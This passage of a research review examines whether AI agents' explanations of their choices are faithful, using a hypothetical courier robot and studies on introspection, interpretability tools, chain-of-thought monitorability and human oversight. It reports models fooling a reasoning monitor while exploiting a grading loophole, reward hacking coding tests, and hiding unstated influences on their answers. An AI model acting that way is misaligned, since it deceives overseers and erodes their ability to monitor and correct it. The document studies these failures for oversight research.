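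That other experiment trained the models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. They became much better at this, but they still tended not to mention the influence when asked for an ordinary explanation. The courier might likewise answer correctly if an overseer asks whether list order affected its choice, but never bring it up otherwise.

The gains from rewarding mentions carried over to question sets not used in training, but mostly not to a different kind of influence. Llama trained on random words scored only 0.18 when tested on opinions. Qwen showed no such transfer, and training on opinions didn't help either model with random words. A courier trained to admit the influence of its users' opinions might therefore still omit the influence of list order unless its training included that too.

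The models could also have learned to earn the reward without becoming more faithful. Cheah and colleagues used equal numbers of insertions that mattered and insertions that did not, so a model that mentioned every insertion, or none, would have earned only half of the available reward. They found no sign that the trained models were copying out more of the question to make sure they mentioned the insertion. But the explanations became shorter, particularly when the model left the insertion out. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention something irrelevant, but they also give an overseer less information.

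Before training began, the researchers labelled which insertions affected the model's decisions, and they never updated those labels. Training can change a model's decisions as well as its explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from decisions shifting to match the original labels, as the researchers acknowledge. If the courier learned to follow the tie rule it cites, its explanation would become true, much as an invented reason can in Cushman's account of rationalising. But if it learned to be swayed by list order because mentioning list order had earned a reward, its decisions would get worse even though its explanation became more faithful.

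### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the action

Both methods require the trainer to know something about the causes of a decision. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward that does not require this knowledge. The reward is higher when a chain of thought reveals more about what the model will do next, and it is meant to help *monitors*, programs that read a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour.

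They have the model produce 16 chains of thought for the same prompt. They divide the probability of an output after its own chain of thought by its average probability across all 16, and the reward is the logarithm of that ratio. Suppose the courier's reasoning ends with "so I'll keep A", which makes the command to keep A 99% likely, and the command's average probability is 52%. Ignoring their adjustments for length and scale, the reward is ln(0.99/0.52), or about 0.64. If the command is 99% likely whatever the courier writes, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero.

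One of their experiments shows why training against a monitor is risky. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model hard mathematics problems and deliberately counted any negative number as correct. They also rewarded the model when a monitor found nothing suspicious in its reasoning. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then exploit the loophole in its answer. Adding the new reward made this less common. The researchers report that the new reward worked across several environments, including one where a model could pass programming tests by writing code that handled only the examples it had seen.

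They prove that a monitor can learn from the reasoning only if it carries information about the output, but that this is not enough. For example, a chain of thought might reveal which program a model is about to write without revealing that the program cheats. They also note that reasoning can meet the requirement simply by quoting part of the output or justifying it after the fact, so a model might earn the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. They did not see this happen, and suggest that models tend to reason step by step and have not fully settled on an output while reasoning.

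The reward also fails to encourage accurate reasons when two options are nearly tied. A courier that always follows its tie rule will keep A whenever the prompt contains these estimates and says that it is on A. Its reasoning adds no information about the action, so its reward is the same whether it names the rule or invents a reason. A courier that picks at random could earn the reward by announcing its pick before it acts. That would give an overseer time to object, but the courier could give any reason for the pick.

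### What a test of ties would need

None of these studies tests ties directly. The closest cases are the moral dilemmas with equal numbers of deaths and Arcuschin and colleagues' pairs of similar values. The model had not already started on one of the options in either case, so neither could show whether the explanation "I kept my earlier choice" was true.

Plunkett and colleagues' method could fill the gap. Researchers could train several copies of one model on thousands of route choices. Every copy would learn to take the faster route when the difference in travel time was above a threshold, which could be one minute for some copies and three for others. Below the threshold, some copies would learn to keep their current route, some to take the first one listed, and some to pick at random. The training examples would never state the threshold or the rule. Researchers would then use the four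 tests for the courier's message to confirm what each copy had learned.

The researchers could then ask each copy, in a new conversation, how it decides when two routes are close and how large a difference it would ignore. If the copies that follow list order also say they keep their plan, models give that explanation whatever the cause. If the copies give different and accurate answers, the researchers could train some of them on correct reports and test whether the skill extends to other choices, such as which supplier to use.

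Finally, the researchers would check whether the trained copies had only learned to recite an answer. They would give the copies more examples of choices that follow a different rule, with no further training on explanations. A copy that had switched from keeping its plan to following list order should then give list order as its reason.

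## Evidence from inside language models

A courier agent may write "I keep my plan when the routes are close" because it is using that rule, or it may only be reciting the sentence. The words would be the same in both cases, but researchers with a copy of the model can also examine the calculation that produces them.

### Reading and changing a model's activity

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called *activations*. It computes these from the layer below and from earlier tokens. The numbers have no labels, so researchers compare them across inputs to work out what they mean. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations just before it answered requests such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activations for the same request about other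 words. The result is a *vector*, a list of numbers that represents bread inside that model.

If the model's activations later resemble this vector, the model is probably representing bread. That doesn't show that the representation affects what the model writes. For example, the courier's activations might represent "equal" because it has just read two similar numbers, even if it then chooses by list order. To test for an effect, researchers add the vector to the activations while the model runs and see whether the output changes, a technique called *steering*. Steering follows the same logic as the four tests for the courier's message, but makes the change inside the model.

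Steering can also disrupt the model's output more generally. When Lindsey added vectors too strongly, Claude models wrote about little except the concept or produced garbled text. Researchers therefore need to compare each vector with an unrelated one added at the same strength.

### Adding 36 and 59

A well-known mismatch between a model's explanation and its internal computation involves simple arithmetic. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while a parallel path used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

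That is the method schools teach, and it is common in people's written explanations of sums. The model learned to add from one kind of example and to explain addition from another, and nothing in its training required the two to match. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three other mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that they add by manipulating the helix, so the schoolbook explanation would probably be unfaithful for them too.

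The Anthropic researchers used an *attribution graph*, which maps how parts of a model's activity combine to produce an output. *Understanding LLMs* explains that researchers first replace the hard-to-interpret parts of the model with more readable substitutes. The graph therefore describes a close imitation of the model, and researchers can check it by steering the original.

An error of this kind may not matter much when the courier explains how it subtracts 11.6 from 12.0, since any correct method gives the same answer. But a courier that chooses between equal options by list order will behave differently from one that follows a tie rule, so a stock explanation of that choice can mislead an overseer about what the courier will do next.

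### A word the model did not choose

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the courier's case, because it tests what a model can report about something it apparently did earlier. It works as follows:

1. The model reads a sentence and a request to say what word comes to mind.
2. The researcher fills in the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread".
3. The researcher asks whether the model meant to say it. Models typically answer that it was an accident.
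4. The researcher repeats the exchange, but adds the vector for "bread" to the model's activations on the original sentence, before the reply.

Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, planting the right word before the reply made Claude Opus 4.1 significantly less likely to disown it. Planting an unrelated word, or planting the right word after the reply, did not have the same effect. The transcript was identical each time, so the model's answer could not have depended only on the text. The model must have used its activity from before the reply, in effect checking whether it had been about to say "bread".

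This may help explain Wang and colleagues' observation that some models return to their original preference after an engineer edits the transcript. If the engineer changes the transcript to show the courier choosing B, the courier's internal activity from just before that choice may still favour A.

The model's claim that it meant to say "bread" was nevertheless false, because the researcher had chosen the word. The model also made up a reason for having said it, although in one case it withdrew the reason as too strange. So even when a model's claim to have chosen something depends on its earlier activity, the reason it gives may not depend on that activity. The courier could likewise be right that it had meant to take A and still invent the part about equal routes.

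The test was also easier than a near-tie would be, because a random word is one the model would almost never have said. If the courier had been 52% likely to keep A and 48% likely to switch, its earlier activity would probably represent both commands, and it might accept either as intended. Lindsey mentions a related result from Laine and colleagues, who asked models to predict which of two rules they would follow when both applied equally well. The models did only marginally better than chance.

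Lindsey tested nine Claude models. Planting the word had the largest effect in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the most capable of them, and a smaller effect in many of the others. A separate experiment suggests how unreliable such abilities are. Lindsey told Opus 4.1 that a researcher might plant a thought in its activations and asked whether it noticed one. At the best layer and strength, it noticed and correctly named the thought about 20% of the time, with no false alarms in 100 trials. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the planted concept. The test with the filled-in word worked best at a different layer, so the two abilities probably have different mechanisms, and the 20% figure does not measure how often the model recognises its own words.

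### Later tests of the planted-thought result

*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) raises the objection that adding a vector might make a model more inclined to say "yes" to any question, including one about planted thoughts. Lindsey had checked for this by planting the same vectors during unrelated questions, and found no increase in "yes" answers. The experiment with the filled-in word also guards against this, since a general push towards agreement should have appeared when Lindsey planted an unrelated word too.

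*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, found that models detected planted concepts under many different prompts with no false alarms, and that no single simple bias explained this. The ability was strongest when the model was acting as the assistant that its later training had produced. Lindsey is a co-author, so this is not an independent replication.

A model's output may also contradict information it holds internally. In *Latent Introspection*, a model wrote that no concept had been planted in its earlier context, though its middle layers contained clear signs that it had detected one. These signs weakened in the last layers before the output. When the prompt included accurate information about how models might introspect, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while the false-alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

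Identifying the concept was harder. The model's answers carried at most 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had planted, while perfect identification would take 3.17 bits if the concepts were equally likely. An overseer who asks whether anything else influenced the courier should therefore give little weight to a "no" and expect the answer to depend on how they explain what to look for.

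### Choices that form before the reasoning

If researchers can predict a model's choice from its activations before it writes any reasoning, the reasoning may have had no effect on the choice. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. An attribution graph suggested that it had calculated 491 while reading the question, and that this early answer influenced its reply more than the tool's result did.

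The courier could similarly choose A while reading its instructions, then call a route planner and keep A whatever the planner returns. With estimates of 12.0 and 11.6, its message about equal routes would sound just as sensible.

But a successful early prediction does not prove that the reasoning had no effect on the choice. The model may lean towards A at first and still need to write out its reasoning to decide, or the reasoning may be able to change that preference if it reveals a serious problem. A prediction can also succeed just because the problem is easy. If A is ten minutes faster, anyone can guess the courier's choice before it starts writing.

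An engineer can distinguish these possibilities by replacing the written reasoning while leaving the earlier activity alone, or by steering the earlier activity while keeping the reasoning text fixed. Suppose the courier's early activity and its reasoning both favour A. The table shows the results expected in the two extreme cases.

| Change | Reasoning is idle | Reasoning determines the choice |
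|---|---|---|
| Replace the reasoning with an argument for B | Stays on A | Switches to B |
| Steer early activity towards B, but keep the original reasoning | Switches to B | Stays on A |
| Steer early activity towards B and let the courier write new reasoning | Switches to B | Switches to B |

The experiment in the last row is the easiest to run, but it cannot distinguish the two cases, because the new reasoning may pass on the effect of the steering. The other experiments are also complicated, because the courier may recognise inserted reasoning as foreign and both paths may contribute in practice.

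If early predictions in near-ties were right 95% of the time, an engineer could rule out a random draw between "keep" at 52% and "switch" at 48%. This would not show that the courier followed a tie rule, because a hidden preference for A or a fixed list order would make its choices just as predictable. To check, the engineer would have to start the courier on B and see whether the early prediction changed to B.

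These checks are becoming more important because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

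### Training models to report their own activity

Researchers can also use measurements of a model's internals to train and check its explanations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li and colleagues used existing interpretability methods to measure what parts of a model represented, what happened when they altered its activations, and which input words affected its output. They then trained models to state these findings in ordinary language. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer some new questions of the same kinds. They generally explained their own computations better than other models could, even when the other models were more capable.

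This suggests that a model has some useful access to its own workings, though researchers disagree about how special that access is. Song and colleagues, whose work Lindsey discusses, found that models predict the outputs of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, and predict their own outputs no better than one would expect from similarity alone. That result concerns outputs, so it doesn't directly contradict Li and colleagues' findings about internal activity.

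Training can teach even small models to report planted concepts. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters that correctly named "volcano" as a planted thought, although that concept had not appeared in its training. A tie rule would be harder to report because it relates a threshold, an earlier choice and two estimates, and may not correspond to any single vector. To train the courier to report the rule, an engineer would first need a reliable way to measure it, because the courier would learn to repeat any measurement errors.

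### Translating activity into text

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) can be trained without known correct answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives the activations for one token and describes them in words. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what the activations encode, so the researchers judge a description by how well the second copy can reconstruct the activations from it.

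They also tested whether a description could identify the cause of a choice. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The reward did appear in the NLA's descriptions. The researchers edited these descriptions to say that even numbers would bring a penalty, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations at a single token. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector instead.

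This is close to what an overseer would want from the courier, since the tool found an unstated influence and changing that influence altered the choice. But the method is less dependable elsewhere. When Claude was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse. The rhyme changed only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

NLA descriptions also contain many false statements. The team checked statements about the text Claude was reading and found those about its general theme more accurate than those about details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports accuracy of 64% for themes, 28% for named people or things and 24% for other details. Statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. All these checks compared statements with the text, so they cannot show how often a description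 gives the right reason for a decision.

The same critique shows that NLAs can reconstruct activations well even when their descriptions are false. NLA training normally begins with Claude's descriptions of what a model might be thinking about. The critics trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on sensible descriptions and another on deliberately false ones. The first eventually accounted for 70% of the variation in the activations and the second for 68%, although 99.3% of the second one's statements were inaccurate. Even for the first, the share of accurate statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main stage of training.

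One possible explanation is that both NLAs usually named the last word correctly, which may be enough to reconstruct much of the activity. The critics used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's training setup, so the figures may not apply to larger NLAs. Still, describing the courier's activity as "two equal routes, staying with the plan" could help reconstruct that activity because the description mentions routes, even if the part about the plan is wrong.

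In the December update, Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and use tools that inspect a model's activity directly. NLAs produce many false statements, so an engineer should treat their descriptions of the courier as hypotheses to test. If a description mentioned list order as a possible influence on a choice, the engineer could reorder the list and see whether the choice changed. A different reading tool could provide another check. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report early results from an improved method for reading out the concepts a model uses in its middle layers.

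### What a direct check of the tie claim would need

To check the explanation "the routes are effectively equal, so I kept my plan" against the courier's internal computation, an engineer first needs to measure how highly the courier values each route before it applies any tie rule. The probability of its final command doesn't measure this, because a courier that follows a tie rule may value the routes almost equally and still write "keep A" 99% of the time.

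The engineer could give the courier thousands of pairs of routes and fit a formula that estimates, from its activations, how long it expects each route to take. But the formula might only be detecting the digits in the prompt. To test whether the courier uses these values, the engineer could steer the value for B upwards and check that the courier switches when B's lead exceeds one minute.

The two values then have to be close, meaning that they differ by less than the lead at which the courier switches. The engineer should measure both values twice, before the courier first chooses A and again when it later decides to stay. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma became more confident in its earlier answer when that answer was visible to it. If the courier's value for A has risen in the same way, the courier may no longer value the routes equally, even though they take effectively the same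 time.

Finally, the engineer has to change the record of the earlier choice and see whether the decision changes. The engineer could edit the text to say that the courier chose B, or leave the text alone and insert that choice into the courier's earlier activity, as Lindsey did with "bread". With B ahead by 0.4 minutes, a courier that follows the tie rule should now take B. Its values for the routes should stay the same, since otherwise the change may have given it a new preference. If A were three minutes faster, the courier should take A regardless of the record.

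This test needs a random vector of the same strength as a control. At a temperature of 1, a 52% chance of keeping A corresponds to a lead of only 0.08 in the model's scores, so almost any disturbance could make "switch" the more likely command. A courier with a working tie rule should keep its choice after a small random disturbance but respond to a change in the record.

Each experiment described so far covers only part of this check. Kumaran and colleagues hid the record of an earlier answer and measured the model's confidence, but they calculated it from the probabilities of the model's answers. Lindsey altered the internal trace of an earlier reply but did not measure the values of competing options. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found an unstated cause and changed it, but the reward for even numbers made the options unequal.

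Researchers could sensibly test the full check on models they had trained to follow known rules for close choices, as proposed in the discussion of training. If the check could not distinguish a model trained to keep its current route from one trained to take the first route listed, they would have no reason to trust its result for a courier whose rule nobody knows.

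## Whether overseers can understand and use the explanations

Even if the courier's message passed all these checks, an overseer would still need to be able to use it, for example to predict the next turn or to notice that the threshold is too large. Few studies have tested whether people can do this. Most have asked people whether they like an explanation or how much they trust the agent, because those are easier to measure with a questionnaire.

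### What people like in an explanation

Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked people to imagine a phone assistant called SAM, which knows that they usually walk or cycle home. One day SAM buys them a bus ticket without asking. Participants compared five explanations that combined up to four elements:

- beliefs, such as that no bicycle was available
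- a desire, to let the user catch the bus
- a valuing, that the bus was faster than walking and that SAM believed speed mattered most to the user
- a link between steps, that SAM had to buy a ticket so that the user could take the bus

Participants ranked the explanation with beliefs and the valuing highest. The explanation with all four elements and the one with only the valuing came next, and the two without the valuing came last. Including the valuing multiplied the odds that people preferred an explanation by about 11, and including beliefs multiplied them by about 2.3.

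Winikoff and Sidorenko concluded that single-factor explanations, which some earlier systems gave, are too short. But an explanation that gave only the valuing ranked about as high as one that gave all four elements, so which factor an explanation includes seems to matter at least as much as how many.

The study measured how much participants liked the explanations, using ratings of how believable, acceptable and comprehensible each one was. It also included one question about trust, but no task in which participants predicted what SAM would do on another day.

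These results are awkward for near-ties, because people like valuings most, and the courier can't truthfully give one such as "I preferred A because it is more dependable" when it has no such preference. It could truthfully offer a different valuing, such as "I keep my plan unless I can be fairly sure that switching saves time." This explains the rule's purpose without ranking the routes. It is unknown whether people would like it as much, since SAM's valuing favoured one option over another.

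### When an explanation did worse than none

Winikoff also ran an experiment on the full and contrastive explanations that software computes from a goal tree. The analysis excluded unreliable responses and covered 104 people. Each read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones, and a third none.

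All participants later compared the two kinds of explanation side by side. They preferred the contrastive one in the first two pancake scenarios and the full one in the third. They preferred the full one in the first drone scenario and had no significant preference in the other two drone scenarios. The groups that saw explanations gave them similar ratings for quality and level of detail.

Contrastive explanations did produce more trust than full ones. Median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones for the pancake robot, and 3.67 and 3.17 for the drone. In two of the six scenarios, people who read contrastive explanations were also more confident that the agent had acted correctly. They felt they understood it better in only one scenario (p = 0.04), which is weak evidence after six such tests.

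Neither kind of explanation raised trust significantly compared with no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the agent had done the right thing than people who read none. Participants preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one in those same two scenarios, so an explanation can be popular and still make people doubt the agent. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce confidence.

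A contrastive explanation can also answer the wrong question. In the third pancake scenario, it explained why the robot used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which may be what participants wanted to know. An overseer can avoid this by naming the alternative, since "Why didn't you turn onto B?" calls for a different answer from the courier than "Why are you late?"

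Winikoff measured liking, trust and self-rated understanding. Winikoff describes the systems as trustworthy, so more trust was a good result here. But the experiment cannot show whether a contrastive explanation would also have raised trust in a robot that had made a mistake.

An earlier study by Omeiza and colleagues, which Winikoff cites, came closer to measuring a useful ability. It compared contrastive explanations of a self-driving car's behaviour with ordinary "why" explanations. The contrastive ones did not significantly improve understanding, but people who read them were significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

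### Reviewing a plan before the agent acts

An overseer can also step in before anything goes wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people working with language-model agents on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers varied how much people took part in each stage.

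In a study by He et al., people who took part in the agents' planning and execution could repair flawed plans and fix mistakes during execution, which improved the results. But taking part did not help them trust good outcomes and distrust bad ones. He et al. think the agents' plausible plans may have misled people into trusting agents that were wrong. Taking part also demanded a lot of mental effort, made people less confident in their decisions, and made the plan worse in some tasks.

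This study measured trust and task performance, including people's ability to correct an agent, but it did not test explanations of why the agent preferred one plan to another. Still, unnecessary corrections are also a risk in the courier case. An overseer who sees that B is 24 seconds ahead might order the robot to switch, even though the estimates are too rough to show that switching would save time.

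### Trust without accuracy

A more direct test is whether an explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had each participant judge eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, to difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but probably could not solve the problem. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

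Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only R1's answers. The other four also saw either R1's reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. Another model wrote the arguments after R1 had answered. The rates for wrong answers below are calculated from the precision and recall that the paper reports.

| What people saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted | Judgements that were correct |
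|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues call the reasoning and the one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative", but their figures do not fully support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones, and judged as accurately as people who saw both sides. They also say that reasoning and one-sided arguments increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but that share was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation.

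The result for arguments on both sides is more promising, because that group accepted the fewest wrong answers. But the drop from 53% to 47% is based on only about 100 judgements of wrong answers per group, so it could easily be chance. The one-sided argument, which is the format closest to the courier's message, had the highest rate of wrong answers accepted.

This experiment measured how well people could judge whether an answer was correct. Either choice was reasonable for the courier, so an overseer is more likely to need to spot a false reason for an acceptable choice than a wrong answer. Palod and colleagues cite a discouraging study by Sharma and colleagues, in which people who saw one response at a time rated responses with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than those with genuine ones.

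*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) measured people's trust in a model and their ability to detect errors in its reasoning, and found a similar problem. People's trust depended most on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. Those who noticed an error reported much less trust, while those who missed it trusted the model about as much as if the reasoning had been sound. If overseers behave the same way, they will probably accept the courier's reason because they don't object to its staying on A.

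### How long written reasoning will stay a usable record

Overseers of a language-model agent can also read its chain of thought, or have another program read it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that read the chain of thought outperform those that see only actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

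Written reasoning may not stay this useful. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several organisations argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* for protecting it, because systems that "think" in human language give people a rare chance to notice an intention to misbehave. They called this opportunity fragile and advised developers to consider how their decisions might affect it. They also wanted developers to keep using other safety methods, because some misbehaviour goes unnoticed even when a monitor reads the reasoning. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever were among the experts who endorsed the paper.

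One possible threat is that models might learn to shape their reasoning text for whoever reads it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported some reassuring evidence about this threat. Researchers gave 13 models problems along with instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, and then continued to fail.

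Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but models had less when they reasoned for longer. In one small open model, this control score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. OpenAI noted that following a formatting instruction is only a stand-in for what overseers fear, and that poor control does not guarantee informative reasoning.

The outlook had worsened by November, when OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The paper measures how well models can control their reasoning text and how well they solve problems without writing out any reasoning, though it calls both measures imperfect. Models that predict text better after their initial training are also better at solving problems without written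 reasoning, and some changes to their architecture improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over reasoning text.

The two reports differ on reinforcement learning. It reduced control in the March example, but it can increase control according to the November study. The March result came from one 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, so it is not strong evidence about larger systems.

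Other evidence supports the November report, including the decline in how useful GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is to monitors, which Lindsey mentioned and *Astra is hard to monitor* discusses. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. They based this conclusion on AISI's tests of frontier models.

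The decline may not be inevitable, since *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training can make reasoning more informative again. But people outside the companies have trouble following the trend. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much seeing the reasoning helps them. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four. Palod and colleagues point out that users of these companies' products have even less information, because they usually see a summary instead of the reasoning itself.

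The trend matters less for the courier's near-tie than for a long and difficult task. A model can compare 12.0 with 11.6 without writing anything down, so the cause of that choice may never have appeared in its chain of thought. Much of this research is also about whether reasoning reveals misconduct, and staying on A is not misconduct. An overseer who wants dependable reports of ties should therefore get them from a source other than the chain of thought.

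### What a report of a tie could contain

The software around the courier already has most of what an overseer needs. It could fill in a standard report whenever the tie rule runs. The following report is an illustration and does not come from a real robot:

> I stayed on route A. I estimated that I had 12.0 minutes left by A and 11.6 by B, a difference of 0.4 minutes. I switch only when the other route is faster by more than 1.0 minute, the error in my estimates. I would have taken B if its estimate had been below 11.0 minutes, or if I had already been on B.

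The table compares it with "The routes are effectively equal, so I kept my plan."

| Part of the report | Illustrative report | One-sentence version | How an overseer could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | A at 12.0 minutes, B at 11.6 | "The routes" | Ask about a third route that is missing |
| Estimated difference | B ahead by 0.4 minutes | Missing | Compare it with the log |
| Threshold | 1.0 minute | "Effectively equal" | Lower it if it is too large |
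| Rule | Keep the current route unless the other one's lead exceeds the threshold | "I kept my plan" | Look for the rule in the software |
| What would have changed the decision | B below 11.0 minutes, or starting on B | Missing | Rerun the decision with that change |

The one-sentence version leaves out the most surprising fact, that the other route was slightly ahead. An overseer who learned this later from the log might think the robot had hidden it. The longer report states this at the start and explains why the lead wasn't enough to make the robot switch.

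The last row also makes the report easier to prove wrong. If B drops to 10.8 minutes while A stays at 12.0 and the robot does not turn, the report was wrong about the robot's rule. The original message can't be checked this way because it leaves out the threshold.

As with a log entry, the program that applies the rule should supply the numbers, because a language model might invent the threshold.

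When no rule settled the choice, the agent's report should say so. For the language-model courier that was 52% likely to keep A, a truthful report would be "A random draw settled this, and I was about equally likely to switch." If the courier could not weigh minutes against crowds, it could ask how many extra minutes avoiding a crowd is worth. The overseer could then supply the missing instruction, which a report of a tie would not have prompted them to do.

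### What fuller reports cost

An overseer may have to read many of these reports. The illustrative report has 66 words, and the original message has 10. If 50 couriers each met 20 near-ties a day, the longer reports would total 66,000 words a day, about the length of a novel. Overseers would soon stop reading them and might miss a report that mattered. The mental effort that He and colleagues observed came from only six tasks.

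An agent can avoid much of this problem by including the important numbers in a short message. "Kept A: B was only 0.4 minutes faster, and I switch for more than 1.0" is five words longer than the original and gives both the difference and the threshold. The rest of the report can stay in the log until someone asks for it.

Software can also compare every report with the log and show people the mismatches and a random sample of the rest. Daily totals would be useful too. Suppose that across the day's 1,000 near-ties, the other route was ahead by an average of 0.4 minutes. No single decision was worth questioning, but together they may have lost up to 400 minutes, before subtracting the time that switching would have taken. The overseer might then lower the threshold or buy better sensors.

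A fuller report may also persuade people without informing them, and this objection is harder to answer. Estimates to a tenth of a minute look carefully measured, even if the robot followed list order and produced the report afterwards. Mentioning B's small lead, which counts against the decision, might make readers more critical, as the arguments on both sides may have done in Palod and colleagues' experiment. But a false report can mention that lead as easily as a true one.

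To measure how serious this problem is, researchers could give each overseer one of the following: the original message, the short message with numbers, the full report or no explanation. They could then ask the overseers what the courier will do when A is at 12.0 minutes and B is at 11.2 or 10.8. Some couriers would follow the tie rule, while others would send the same reports but follow list order. The researchers would pay overseers for correct predictions and for identifying the couriers whose reports were false.

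Half of the overseers should also be able to rerun a decision with the list reversed. The reports from both kinds of courier would look alike, so overseers who could only read them would do no better than chance at identifying the false ones. Fuller reports would do harm if they made these overseers more confident without making them more accurate. The extra detail would be worth the time to read if it led the overseers who could rerun decisions to run the right test sooner.
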